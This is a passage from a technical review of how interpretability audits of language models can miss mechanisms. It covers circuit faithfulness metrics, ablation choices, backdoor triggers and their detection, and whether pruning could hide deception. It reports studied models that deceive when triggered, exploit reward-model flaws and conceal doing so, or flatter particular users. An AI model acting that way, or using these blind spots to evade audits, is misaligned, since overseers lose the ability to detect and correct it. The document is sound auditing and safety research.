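Running the circuit alone reveals any discarded mechanism that was contributing to the answer, whether it had one part or 150. A dormant back-up contributes nothing while the circuit is working, so it shows up only when the researcher removes the circuit. Testing parts one at a time finds a mechanism only if it is concentrated rather than spread across many parts. None of these tests finds a mechanism that the chosen inputs never activated.

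### Running the circuit alone

*Slaying the Hydra* gives a common form of the faithfulness score, which compares the circuit on its own with the full model:

faithfulness = (Y(circuit only) − Y(nothing)) / (Y(full model) − Y(nothing))

Y measures the behaviour, for example by how much higher the right answer scores than a wrong one, averaged over many prompts. "Nothing" means the researcher has patched every component.

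A score of 1 shows that the circuit is enough to produce the average behaviour, but not that the discarded parts are inactive or useless. If one of them is a back-up, the circuit still works when the researcher knocks it out with the rest, so the score stays at 1. Discarded mechanisms can also cancel each other out. If pruning removes both B, which adds 0.15, and a mechanism that subtracts 0.15, the circuit still scores 1.

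Real circuits leave out parts that oppose the right answer. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) examines how a model picks up labels from examples in its prompt. A circuit of 79 attention heads kept about 60% of the right answer's margin. A circuit of 189 heads had a larger margin than the intact model, because many of the late heads it left out reduce the margin on balance. In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024), one circuit scored 3.48, meaning its margin was about three and a half times the full model's, and another scored 0.07. Lowering the cut-off to admit more features moved the score towards 1, but not steadily. A score near 1 can therefore partly reflect where the researcher stopped adding parts.

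An average can also hide failures on individual inputs. Suppose the right answer leads by 2 on every prompt in the full model. In the circuit, it leads by 5 on half the prompts and trails by 1 on the other half. The average lead is still 2, so faithfulness is 100%, but the circuit gives the wrong answer half the time. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* credits this warning about averages to a 2024 paper by Miller, Chughtai and Saunders. It also cites later work by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, who found that the GPT-2 circuit for indirect object identification can fail systematically on harmless inputs.

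### What "knocking out" removes

That 2024 paper is mainly about how much the score depends on the test. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that define an ablation:

- the size of the units, such as heads, neurons or features
- whether to ablate whole components, single connections or complete paths
- the replacement value
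- the token positions
- whether to destroy the signal in a normal run or restore it in a corrupted one
- whether to do this to the circuit or to everything else

The seven earlier studies they compared each used a different combination. They found that small changes that seemed reasonable could alter the score considerably, and concluded that a faithfulness score depends on the researcher's method as well as the circuit.

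The choice of replacement value matters especially for an audit. Mean ablation replaces a component's activity with its average over a set of prompts. Like patching, it deletes only information that varies across the prompts. Miller and colleagues consider this desirable because it isolates the task and leaves general abilities such as grammar intact. But if every test prompt contains a sign that the model is being evaluated, the components that respond to the sign have much the same activity on every prompt. Ablation then barely changes them, and a circuit that omits them can look sufficient.

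When prompts come in matched pairs, patching is more limited than mean ablation. Gao and colleagues point out that patching misses a critical part whose activity differs between pairs but not within them. They report that mean ablation gave much more complete circuits. Patching made good scores easier to reach but produced "qualitatively unsatisfying" circuits. Replacing activity with zeros would also remove the constant information, but it can push the model into states that never occur in normal use, which makes the damage hard to interpret.

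### Removing the circuit

To measure completeness, *Slaying the Hydra* uses a score called "kill", the share of the behaviour that disappears with the circuit:

kill = (Y(full model) − Y(circuit removed)) / (Y(full model) − Y(nothing))

If a back-up takes over completely, the score is 0. If nothing survives, it is 1.

A score of 1 is good evidence against an independent back-up on the tested prompts, but it doesn't rule out a back-up that shares parts with the circuit, because removing the circuit removes the shared parts and makes the back-up fail too.

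The result also depends on how behaviour is measured. In the earlier example, the model gives its answer only when the total passes 0.90. Removing A leaves 0.15, so accuracy falls to zero and A appears complete, although the answer also depends on B. An auditor who measured the total instead of accuracy would see the remaining 0.15.

A high kill score may also mean that the circuit contains something every task needs. *Slaying the Hydra* therefore subtracts the average damage to the model's other tasks from the score. If removing a circuit destroys 90% of the target behaviour and an average of 30% of the others, its "net" score is 0.6.

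Finding the back-ups takes further work. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* removed the original circuit and repeated the search, but found no circuit with a faithfulness above 0.0004. Removing only the 20 most necessary connections gave a result similarly close to zero.

*Slaying the Hydra* instead holds some later components at their normal values during the ablation, so they cannot compensate. In GPT-2's circuit for indirect object identification, the main name movers had an effect of only 0.14 in an ordinary test, against 0.74 for their back-ups. With later components held in place, the main name movers had an effect of 1.16 and the back-ups 0.60. The method averages over randomly chosen sets of components to hold, so the researcher does not have to know in advance which ones are back-ups. The double ablation by Gong and colleagues, by contrast, needs a known starting point.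 The main experiments were limited to attention heads, so a back-up made of neurons could still compensate.

### Removing discarded features one at a time

A feature with low influence in an attribution graph could still have a large effect in the real model. Ameisen and colleagues tested this on 20 prompts by ablating every feature in each graph and recording how much the activations of later features changed. The average rank correlation between a feature's influence on a later feature and the measured effect of ablating it was 0.72. In their three example plots, relatively few pairs had low influence but a large effect.

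This is reassuring about concentrated mechanisms, because if the influence score often missed strong connections between features, the plots would contain many such pairs. But the correlation is far from perfect, and 20 prompts are too few to rule out uncommon exceptions. Some of the agreement is also nearly automatic, because the graph's edges describe linear effects. With attention fixed, ablating a feature is almost certain to reproduce its direct effects, so only the indirect effects provide a real test.

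The results provide little evidence about diffuse mechanisms. If a feature has an influence of 0.001 and ablating it has an effect of 0.001, the graph represents it correctly. But all 150 parts of B could have values this small, in which case pruning would discard the whole mechanism even if influence and ablation effect were perfectly correlated.

The ablations also don't rule out back-ups. Each ablation covered three layers and fixed their MLP outputs in advance, which overwrites at least some of the compensation that would normally occur. The ablations did not test features that the dictionary never learned.

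Even parts that belong to a working circuit often fail single-part tests. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) introduces further training that concentrates a behaviour in fewer connections, and compares the resulting circuits with those from models without it. The paper reports how many connections in each circuit lowered accuracy by at least 0.05 when switched off individually. Circuits from models without the training had a median of 416 connections, but the median number that met this threshold was zero. In condensed circuits with at most eight connections, every connection met it.

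Condensed circuits can be small enough to test exhaustively. Testing every subset of the connections in 19 of them showed that one circuit kept 12 connections when three were enough. But the extra training used to condense circuits changes the model, so an auditor would have to show that the hidden mechanism in the original model was still there afterwards.

### A bound on the largest missed part

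Testing every discarded part takes too long in a large model, so Kramár and colleagues proposed a statistical check for their method AtP*. The researcher first sets aside the parts with the highest estimated effects, 1,024 in their example. The check then works as follows:

1. Draw a random subset of parts, including each one with a small probability p. For this kind of sampling, they tried 1% and 3%.
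2. Patch the whole subset at once and record the change in the output.
3. Repeat this many times.
4. For each part, take the average change over subsets that contain it and subtract the average over subsets that do not. This estimates the part's own effect.
5. Find the smallest θ for which a t-test rejects, for every remaining part, the hypothesis that its effect is θ or more.

The test statistic in step 5 is

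t = (θ − |estimated effect|) / standard error

θ is then an upper bound on the effect of any single part outside the top 1,024. Kramár and colleagues calculated bounds at confidence levels of 90%, 99% and 99.9% for Pythia-12B. In one case, the bound approached the largest missed effect after a fairly small number of samples. In another, which averaged over many prompt pairs and had no large missed effect, it kept falling as the samples accumulated. Checking the average over many prompts this way took much less compute than patching the 1,024 top parts on each prompt pair.

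The bound assumes that effects roughly add up and that the measurements are roughly normally distributed. If parts interact in pairs, the estimate for each part is off by p times the sum of its interactions. For an OR gate whose two inputs have a joint effect of 1, each input has an effect of 0 alone but an estimate of 0.03 when p is 3%. This error is useful because it is a faint sign of the redundancy. With three interchangeable inputs, the estimate shrinks to 0.03², or 0.0009, because a subset has an effect only if it contains all three.

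Even if the assumptions hold, the bound only limits each part's effect on its own. Suppose an auditor shows with 99.9% confidence that no discarded part has an effect above 0.002. All of B's parts are below that, but together they contribute 0.15. If pruning discarded 10,000 parts, the bound would allow a joint effect of up to 20, while the full model's total in this example is 1.

The average change in output across the same samples is a better clue. With p at 3%, a random subset includes an average of 4.5 of B's 150 parts, so it changes the output by an average of 0.0045. Dividing by p gives 0.15, which is the joint effect of all the discarded parts if their individual effects add up. Kramár and colleagues do not use this figure, but an auditor could calculate it without running the model again.

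### Removing discarded parts together

Removing the discarded parts together is a more direct test. Suppose the measured effect of any ablation varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 0.01. A researcher then needs 400 prompts to distinguish an effect of 0.001 from zero by two standard errors. Testing each of B's 150 parts this way takes 60,000 ablations, and every part still falls below a cut-off of 0.01. Removing all 150 at once changes the output by 0.15, which is obvious on a single prompt.

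Removing a growing share of a group also helps to tell a diffuse mechanism from a redundant one. The table compares B with ten interchangeable copies of a part, any one of which can supply 0.15:

| Share of the group removed | Loss from B | Loss from the ten copies |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.015 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.075 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.135 | 0 |
| 100% | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The loss grows in proportion to the share of B removed, whereas the copies seem irrelevant until the last one is removed. The six neurons behind "an" in Llama-3.1-8B behaved much like the copies.

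It is hard to know which parts to group. Kramár and colleagues also tried dividing parts into random blocks and patching each block, but this scatters a diffuse mechanism's parts across many blocks. If a researcher divides 10,000 discarded parts, including B's, into 100 random blocks, each block contains 1.5 of B's parts on average and has an effect of 0.0015. Grouping by layer, by position in the text or by similar labels works better if B's parts share that property.

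An auditor who doesn't know how to group the parts can still remove the whole remainder, which repeats the faithfulness test. The resulting loss shows the remainder's net effect but not what the remainder does. Removing so much at once may also damage general abilities, so a large loss doesn't prove that there is a hidden mechanism.

### Seventy-five circuits for two tasks' worth of caution

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* shows what these tests can and cannot establish when run carefully. The main task was simple copying: the model sees a sequence such as A B C D, some unrelated words and then A B C again, and has to produce D. The researchers used ACDC on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They drew the words either from one of four frequency bands in the training text or from a mixture of all four, and ran each search three times with new words, which produced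 75 circuits.

The circuits passed the usual checks. Each did better than 100 random circuits of the same size. Removing the circuit left accuracy at 0% in 69 cases and at most 0.44% in the other six. But the circuits differed a good deal from one another. In the largest model, two circuits from different frequency bands shared an average of 37% of their combined connections, compared with 39% for two from the same band.

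Despite these differences, the circuits did the same job. A circuit's accuracy was almost unchanged on new words from the same band. Connections found in only one band gave 81–97% as much benefit on the other bands as on their own. In all but the smallest model, the connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy that the strictly shared core lacked.

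To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to copy a word after one cue and recall a memorised answer after another. The two kinds of circuit overlapped much less, and connections specific to one task did not help with the other. Insensitive tests are therefore unlikely to explain the agreement between the 75 circuits, at least for differences this large.

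Removing a circuit destroyed the behaviour almost every time, even though other searches had found different circuits for it. This is probably because the circuits all relied on some of the same connections. An auditor therefore cannot conclude from a perfect removal score that a circuit contains everything that can contribute to the behaviour.

The researchers also compared two tests of a circuit. The strict test keeps only the selected connections. The lenient test keeps every outgoing connection of any component that has at least one selected connection, which restores some discarded connections. They applied both tests to the core that all five conditions shared. Accuracy was 22 percentage points higher under the lenient test in the smallest model and 85 points higher in the largest, where it rose from about 12% to about 97%.

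An auditor who used the lenient test would attribute the model's behavior to a small set of connections when it mostly depends on discarded ones. Miller and colleagues had noted a similar mismatch in the GPT-2 circuit for indirect object identification, whose discoverers specified it by its connections but tested whole components.

These findings come from one family of small models and two narrow tasks, and the researchers repeated only the main tests on subject–verb agreement. The findings also concern connections between heads and MLPs, so whether circuits made of features vary as much is an open question. Repeating the searches also takes a lot of GPU time. The 75 copying circuits took 736 hours, or about ten hours each.

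### What to report beside a pruned circuit

*MechRL* (2026), which trains agents to find circuits, proposes three checks on the result. The circuit should contain the components that earlier human analysis identified, removing it should destroy the behaviour, and a random circuit of the same size should fail. These are sensible minimum requirements, but no earlier analysis exists for a behaviour nobody has found before, and none of the three checks examines the discarded parts as a group. An auditor should therefore also report:

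- the selection rule and its threshold, the number of parts kept and discarded, and all six of the choices that Miller and colleagues list
- faithfulness with only the selected connections in place, including the worst results on single inputs and the share of inputs on which the answer changes
- how much of the behaviour survives removal of the circuit, on a continuous scale, and how much the removal damages other tasks
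- the effect of removing all the discarded parts together, and of removing meaningful groups of them in increasing shares
- an upper bound on the effect of any single discarded part, with its confidence level and a clear statement that it does not limit their joint effect
- how far the circuit changes over at least three searches, the minimum that *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recommends, and which connections appear in most of them
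- for circuits made of features, how much of the result depends on reconstruction error that the test left in place
- the inputs used for every figure, because a mechanism that was inactive on all of them would pass each of these tests

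## Computations that run only on a rare trigger

An auditor can miss a computation that runs only on a rare trigger for three reasons:

- None of the prompts contains the trigger, so the computation never runs.
- The dictionary never learned a feature for the computation, so even a prompt with the trigger shows it only as reconstruction error.
- The dictionary has the right feature, but the feature is off on ordinary prompts, so an attribution graph has no node for it.

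A trigger missing from the sample affects every method that runs the model, including reading its answers, whereas missing features and missing nodes come from the interpretability tool itself.

Most of the evidence comes from backdoors, which are behaviours that someone trains into a model and that appear only when the input contains a trigger, such as a password.

### The odds of never seeing the trigger

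If a fraction p of all prompts contain the trigger and the auditor draws N prompts at random, the chance that none of them contains it is

(1 − p)^N ≈ e^(−pN)

For a trigger in one prompt in a million, this gives:

| Prompts examined | Chance of missing the trigger |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.999 |
| 100,000 | 0.90 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.37 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.05 |

Even 1,000 prompts is a lot for attribution graphs, because someone has to read each graph. Suppose an auditor checks 100,000 prompts for a computation whose trigger occurs in one prompt in a million, using a tool that always detects the computation when it runs. By the formula from the first section, finding nothing lowers the probability that the computation exists from 10% to only 9.1%. The auditor can conclude with 95% confidence only that the trigger occurs in fewer than about one prompt in 33,000. If users send the model 100 million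 prompts a day, a one-in-a-million trigger comes up about 100 times a day.

The calculation assumes that the auditor's prompts resemble real use, which may be false. If a backdoor depends on the current year, the trigger could be absent from every prompt in this year's audit and present in every prompt next year. A password is even harder to find by chance, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² strings of five tokens.

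Triggers are often less exact than their designers intended. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) tested backdoored models with random fragments of their triggers. In models based on Gemma 3 270M, a single token from the trigger set off the behaviour about half the time. Models based on Phi-4-mini were less sensitive to fragments. An attacker could probably also train a model to ignore inexact triggers. Still, many backdoors are more likely to be discovered by accident than they would be if only the exact trigger worked.

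### How a rare concept gets a feature, or doesn't

A dictionary has room for a limited number of features, and training tends to use them for common concepts. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) describes a simple model in which every concept without a feature adds the same amount to the loss each time it occurs. A dictionary with N features then has the lowest loss if it learns the N most common concepts. Rarer concepts get no feature, however important they are to the network's behaviour.

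Larger dictionaries capture rarer concepts. *Decoding Dark Matter* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2024) cites earlier evidence that a concept found once in a billion tokens may need a dictionary with a billion features. If prompts average 100 tokens, a one-token trigger that appears in one prompt in a million occurs once in 100 million tokens. By the same rule, it would need a dictionary of about 100 million features, more than three times the size of the one for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The rule is rough, and several broader features may still identify a concept together when it has no feature of its own.

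Common concepts can also take up more than their share of the features. Michaud and colleagues trained small dictionaries on points around a circle and found that the loss kept falling as dozens of features divided the circle into ever smaller arcs. Adding detail to a common, continuous concept may therefore reduce a dictionary's loss more than learning a new, rare one. In one simulation with a single continuous concept, a dictionary with 100 million features covered only 3 million concepts. Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real dictionaries behave this way. When they also varied the points' distance from the centre, the loss levelled off early. The problem would be much smaller if real dictionaries behaved like that.

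In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) used a real backdoor to test the effect of trigger frequency. They studied the Gaperon models, which learned in pretraining to continue an English prompt in French or German after a fixed three-word Latin phrase. They trained dictionaries on text in which about 0.02% or 1% of the examples contained a trigger, then measured how well single features separated the end of the trigger from other text. Their measure was the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect detector.

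For the French trigger at layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, the best feature scored 0.946 at the lower frequency and 1.000 at the higher one, while the median score rose from 0.324 to 1.000. At layer 26, the best score rose from 0.296 to 0.868. Making the trigger more frequent in the dictionary's training text thus made the features much more reliable, although the model was the same. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger cannot add it to the training text, and a frequency of 0.02% is still 200 times as high as one in a million.

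### Dictionaries for a chosen subject

If a concept is too rare in general text, researchers can train the dictionary on text where it is common. Muhamed and colleagues proposed this early on with Specialized Sparse Autoencoders. They start with a small sample of text on a subject, search a large corpus for similar passages, and continue training an existing dictionary on the results. For physics, they expanded a sample of 9,200 tokens to 13.9 million. The resulting dictionary had features for a larger share of the rare words in physics papers than a dictionary they had trained further on the whole corpus.

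They also changed the loss to give more weight to badly reconstructed examples:

tilted loss = (1/t) · log(average of e^(t · loss))

As t approaches zero, the tilted loss becomes the ordinary average, and when t is very large, it depends almost entirely on the worst example. Suppose 999 passages have a loss of 0.1 and one rare passage has a loss of 1. Reducing the rare passage's loss to 0.1 lowers the ordinary average by only 0.0009. With t = 10, it lowers the tilted loss by 0.22, about 245 times as much. In a very small model, training with the tilted loss reduced the error on rare tokens but slightly raised the average error. The features also tended to be broader, which makes them better for detecting rare concepts than for controlling them precisely.

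Muhamed and colleagues used dictionaries to remove gender information from a classifier that had learned to tell professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses. Accuracy for the group it classified least accurately, such as male nurses, was 76.0% with a general dictionary and 88.5% with a specialised one. When the researchers retrained the classifier after removing the gender features, the figures were 89.0% and 89.5%, so the specialised dictionary's advantage shrank from 12.5 percentage points to 0.5. Gender is also a common concept, so the test provides little evidence about rare triggers.

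Later methods keep the original dictionary intact. *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues, 2025) trains a small second dictionary on the first one's reconstruction error in a chosen domain and adds the two outputs. For Russian text in Qwen2.5-7B, the share of variance explained rose from 46% to 73%, although the second dictionary had only 1,024 features and used about five at a time. The share for general text barely changed. Retraining the whole dictionary on United Nations debates also raised the share for the debates, but it lowered the share for general text from 72% to 52%.

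*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) argues for training dictionaries on a single domain from the start. Its medical dictionaries had more specific and interpretable features than general ones of the same size. It also concludes that a dictionary of reasonable size can learn all the features a domain requires. This conclusion is too optimistic because it rests on low reconstruction error, which a dictionary can achieve with the wrong features.

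All these methods are useful to an auditor who already has a subject in mind, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. The tilted loss is the most promising for an unknown trigger because it doesn't require a description of the rare concept, but the trigger must still occur in the training text. Applying it to a dictionary's general training text would be a reasonable precaution if the extra compute is available.

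### Looking for features that are off

A feature that is off on every audit prompt is still in the dictionary. An auditor can read its label or switch it on and watch the output, but first has to find it among millions of others. Labels for rare features are also unreliable because they are based on few examples. A feature that fires once in 100 million tokens would provide only about ten examples in a billion tokens of text.

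If the auditor has a copy of the model from before the suspected tampering, comparing the two models can narrow the search. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, tested two ways to do this on SmolLM2-360M, a 360-million-parameter model. Kumar fine-tuned it to write database code with a security hole when the prompt said "Current Year: 2024" and safe code when the year was 2023. The first method trained a dictionary to reconstruct the difference between the original and fine-tuned models' activations. The second trained a crosscoder, with an L1 penalty, to reconstruct both models' activations together.

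Kumar gave each feature a score for how well it isolated the backdoor:

score = F1 · (1 − false positive rate)

At the main layer, the best feature of the difference dictionary scored 0.40. The best crosscoder feature scored 0.01 after one kind of fine-tuning and 0 after another.

A score of 0.40 out of 1 looks mediocre, but it is the highest score the test allows. Kumar counted a feature as active only on samples above its own 95th percentile, which means at most 5% of the 2,500 samples, or 125. Since 500 samples contained the trigger, recall could not exceed 125/500 = 0.25. If all 125 active samples contain the trigger, precision is 1 and the false positive rate is 0, so

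score = (2 · 1 · 0.25) / (1 + 0.25) = 0.40

A feature that fired on all 500 triggered samples and no others would also score 0.40. Kumar acknowledges that the threshold limits recall, but still describes the result as missing 75% of backdoor activations. The test can't show this, because it counts the other 375 triggered samples as inactive even if the feature fires on them.

The crosscoder's score is surprisingly low. If a feature's 125 strongest samples were chosen at random, about 25 would contain the trigger and the score would be about 0.08. At the main layer, the best of the crosscoder's 30,720 features scored lower than that. Perhaps most of its features hardly fired, since Kumar trained each dictionary on only 250,000 tokens. However, the crosscoder reached 0.235 at one later layer after full fine-tuning. The results show that this crosscoder failed, but they aren't strong evidence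 against crosscoders in general. Kumar did not test BatchTopK crosscoders, which avoid many of the artefacts of the L1 penalty.

The difference dictionary achieved perfect separation under favourable conditions. Poisoned examples made up 40% of the fine-tuning data, because lower shares had not been enough in preliminary experiments with small models. One in five test samples contained the trigger, and Kumar used the trigger labels to choose the best feature. Without those labels, an auditor would have 30,720 candidate features and no score to rank them by. Kumar also did not test whether suppressing the feature stops the insecure code, so the feature may only detect the trigger.

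### Working back to the trigger

An auditor who can guess the bad behaviour but not its trigger could try to work backwards from the behaviour to the trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues (2025) did this in *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* with versions of Llama 3.1 8B. For example, they trained one version to reply "I won't answer because I don't like fruit" whenever a prompt was about fruit.

Their simplest method takes ordinary prompts without the trigger and calculates which change in the activations would make the suspicious answer more likely. It then ranks the dictionary's features by how well they match that change. A second method trains a sparse combination of features to produce the answer when added to the activations. Both methods can find features that are off, so they don't need a prompt with the trigger.

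On the fruit model, the simple method's top two features were about fruit and harvests. For a backdoor that required both fruit and snow sports, the method found snow first, then fruit once the researchers used prompts about snow. In a blind test, one researcher built a backdoor and another, given only the response, correctly identified the trigger as astrology combined with prophetic language.

The methods failed in more realistic settings. The researchers fine-tuned a model on invented documents saying that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas, but they could not work back from the warning about bananas to peanuts. They also asked an unmodified model to "Name two moons" and tried to work back from the answer "Phobos and Deimos" to Mars. The simple method found a feature related to Mars in only one of three layers, mixed in with unrelated features. The trained combinations made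 the model give the right answer, but their main features had no apparent connection to Mars.

Qin and colleagues suggest that realistic mechanisms may be harder to trace, or that their methods may be too weak. The toy backdoors were also easy cases, since each had one fixed response that contained a clue to its trigger.

Bullwinkel and colleagues get the model to reveal the trigger, without using a dictionary. Their scanner works in four steps:

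1. Give the model only the text that normally comes just before a user's message and let it continue in 510 different ways. Backdoored models often reproduce examples from their poisoned training data.
2. Look for strings that recur in the output.
3. Put candidate strings in front of ordinary prompts and rank them by three signs of a trigger: the rest of the prompt pays little attention to the string, the model becomes more certain of its next words, and its answer differs from the usual one.
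4. Check whether any of the top ten candidates changes the model's behaviour substantially.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models trained to repeat a fixed phrase, with no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also detected five of six models trained to write insecure code. In the undetected models, the trigger either did not appear among the recurring strings or ranked below the top ten.

This scan is a practical way to handle missing prompts, and anyone who downloads a model of uncertain origin should consider running one. It needs neither a clean copy of the model nor a guess at the trigger, but its last step needs a way to measure the change in behaviour. The researchers used different measures for fixed phrases and insecure code. The scan also relies on the model having memorised a particular string. All the test backdoors came from fine-tuning and most had fixed triggers, so the results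 may not extend to a trigger such as "the user seems unlikely to check the work", which has no fixed wording.

### What backdoors look like once triggered

When researchers know the trigger, they often find that a few features control the behaviour. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) compared clean and backdoored versions of Qwen3-8B on the same triggered prompts. For each of three backdoors, the researchers kept the ten features whose average activation changed most between the two versions. Five features were in the top ten for at least two backdoors. The dictionary has about 65,000 features, so even one such match would be very unlikely by chance.

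The shared features also affected four backdoors that the researchers had not used to find those features. Suppressing one feature reduced the success rate of a backdoor that made the model misjudge the sentiment of a text by 96%. It also reduced the success rate of a backdoor that made the model give harmful advice to users in certain countries by 79%. Amplifying a different feature produced the wrong sentiment on 89% of prompts without a trigger. Blocking the shared features during fine-tuning kept most of the backdoors from forming.

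Not all backdoors depended on these features. For a backdoor that the researchers had inserted by editing the weights directly, suppressing any single feature reduced the success rate by at most 42%. A detector trained on one backdoor transferred only moderately well to others, with an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.81 across six models (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection). Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that some backdoors may use "alternative or more distributed mechanisms". Such mechanisms would be hard to detect with their method, which keeps only the ten largest changes. The success of suppressing features is therefore better evidence that a backdoor is concentrated in a few of them than the short list is.

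Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* that the form of a backdoor depends on how the attacker poisons the data. Suppose an attacker wants a news classifier to label any story with a trigger as sports. In a dirty-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger to business stories and relabels them as sports. In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to real sports stories, so the model learns to associate it with sports even though every label is correct.

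For each attack on Gemma 2 9B, the researchers took the 60 features that contributed most to the change in the answer. They compared each feature's activity in clean and poisoned models, with and without the trigger. In three dirty-label attacks, an average of 51% of these features fired strongly only when the poisoned model saw the trigger. In three clean-label attacks, the share was 21%, and the largest group consisted of "mixed" features that also fired on ordinary inputs. One such feature had an average activation of about 27 without the backdoor and 53 when the trigger activated the backdoor. It would appear in graphs of ordinary prompts without looking suspicious.

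Zeng and colleagues also found features that the backdoor switches off. One had an average activation of zero when the poisoned model received the trigger and between 13 and 16 in the other three conditions. Its disappearance pushed the answer towards the attacker's label more than the other three example features did. An attribution graph of the triggered prompt would leave this feature out because it is inactive, so even an auditor who had found the trigger could miss part of the mechanism.

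After the researchers reset suspicious features to normal values, the backdoors rarely worked. In most of the dirty-label settings they succeeded no more than 10.8% of the time, and in most of the clean-label settings no more than 15.4%. Clean-label backdoors were therefore fairly easy to suppress, even though they overlapped more with ordinary processing. The study looked only at top-ranked features, so its counts don't measure how much of the effect came from many small changes.

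Suppressing a feature that detects a trigger may not stop the triggered behaviour. In the Gaperon models, Antoun and colleagues found features in attention and MLP outputs that detected the trigger almost perfectly, but ablating them rarely stopped the switch to another language. Ablating some features in the residual stream, however, reduced the share of triggered prompts that switched to French by up to 79 percentage points, and amplifying a single feature caused up to 95% of ordinary English prompts to continue in French. An auditor can still use a detector as a warning, but to show that a mechanism is concentrated, researchers have to change the model's behaviour by intervening on it.

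### Would ordinary training produce similar mechanisms?

Implanted backdoors may be easier to find than behaviour that arises by accident. A typical backdoor has one trigger and one kind of response, and its training data include many similar prompts without the trigger, so the model can fit the data by learning a single switch. In ordinary training, a habit such as cutting corners when nobody seems to be checking would come from many different documents or tasks, with no fixed wording and no matching counterexamples.

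Clean-label attacks are a little closer to this situation, because every label is correct and the model only learns a correlation. The larger share of mixed features in those attacks suggests that accidental behaviours might overlap more with a model's normal abilities. The failure to trace "Phobos and Deimos" back to Mars in an unmodified model is weak evidence for this too, since the method may have caused the failure.

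Ordinary training can also produce concentrated mechanisms, such as the circuits for subject–verb agreement and the six neurons behind "an". The Gaperon backdoors also come from pretraining and reuse the model's existing language machinery, yet Antoun and colleagues could control the French one through a few features. A mechanism can therefore reuse normal parts without being diffuse. However, those backdoors had fixed, deliberately planted triggers.

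None of these backdoor studies measured how concentrated an accidental, rarely triggered behaviour is. Researchers could measure this by collecting real cases of rare misbehaviour from a model's use and writing matched prompts on which the model behaves well. They could then suppress growing numbers of features and record how quickly the misbehaviour disappears. Until someone does this for a range of behaviours, an auditor should treat a tool's success on implanted backdoors as an optimistic estimate of how well it would detect accidental misbehaviour.

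## Could pruning hide deception from an auditor?

The argument that pruning could hide deception from an auditor has four premises:

1. The tools drop small, redundant and rare contributions.
2. A deceptive computation could take one of these forms.
3. The dropped part would then contain what the auditor needs.
4. The auditor has no other evidence that would reveal it.

Deception here means misleading people about what a model is doing or why. If all four premises are true of a model, an auditor could examine it carefully, find nothing and approve it. The premises are not independent. For example, a computation that runs only on a rare trigger is missing from both attribution graphs and ordinary tests of behaviour for the same reason.

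### What the tools drop

The premise about the tools has the most support, but it has exceptions. For example, a dictionary can learn a single feature for a diffuse signal that recurs often enough.

Tools for automated auditors add their own selection steps. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent a tool based on a sparse autoencoder. The tool ran the model under investigation on 50 generic prompts and kept the top 50 features at each token. A language model then judged whether the features at each token had a common theme, and the tool discarded the tokens where they did not. The researchers filtered the raw output because it was too long and noisy for the agent to use. But if a model is dealing with a user's question and a hidden aim at the same token, the features there might look incoherent, and the tool would then discard that token.

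### What form would deception take?

A model could deceive people only when a rare trigger is present and be honest the rest of the time. For example, one AuditBench model gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback but treats everyone else normally. An auditor who never claims to work at Anthropic would not see this behavior.

It is less clear whether deception could also be diffuse or redundant. A goal that affects many kinds of behaviour probably needs a shared representation, and dictionaries are fairly good at finding those. The best-studied example fits this view. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit flaws in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and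 colleagues, 2026) describes the two stages of this training. The first used invented documents about an Oxford study that listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes. The second taught the model to act on 47 of them and to conceal that it was doing so. The model also began to act on listed preferences it had not been trained to satisfy, which suggests that it had learned a general goal as well as the specific behaviours it was taught.

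Lindsey and colleagues trained a dictionary of 10 million features on this model and found a feature for the invented study. In ordinary text, it fired almost only on passages about the study or its list. But it also fired in all 100 short human-assistant dialogues they tried, whatever the subject. When they removed the dialogue format from the same messages, it fired on only one of them.

Suppressing this feature and several related ones made the model less likely to follow a poem with a second verse about the poem itself. The probability fell from about 48% to 12%. In an answer about law schools, the share of responses that ended by recommending a call to the emergency services fell from 42% to 6%. This hidden goal was about as easy to find as an auditor could hope for, because it depended on a few features active in almost every conversation.

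The causes of one of the model's habits were more spread out. When a user asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". In the attribution graph, the path from the reward-model features to this answer was weak, and stronger paths came from features for herbs and other things unrelated to chocolate. Lindsey and colleagues infer that training had "hardwired" chocolate into the model's responses about recipes in general. Yet when they suppressed the reward-model features, the answer changed to "vegetables". Like mechanism B in the worked example, which supplied only 15% of the total, the weak path determined whether the model gave its answer. A stricter pruning threshold might have removed this path, and the graph would then have shown the habit without its link to the reward-model features.

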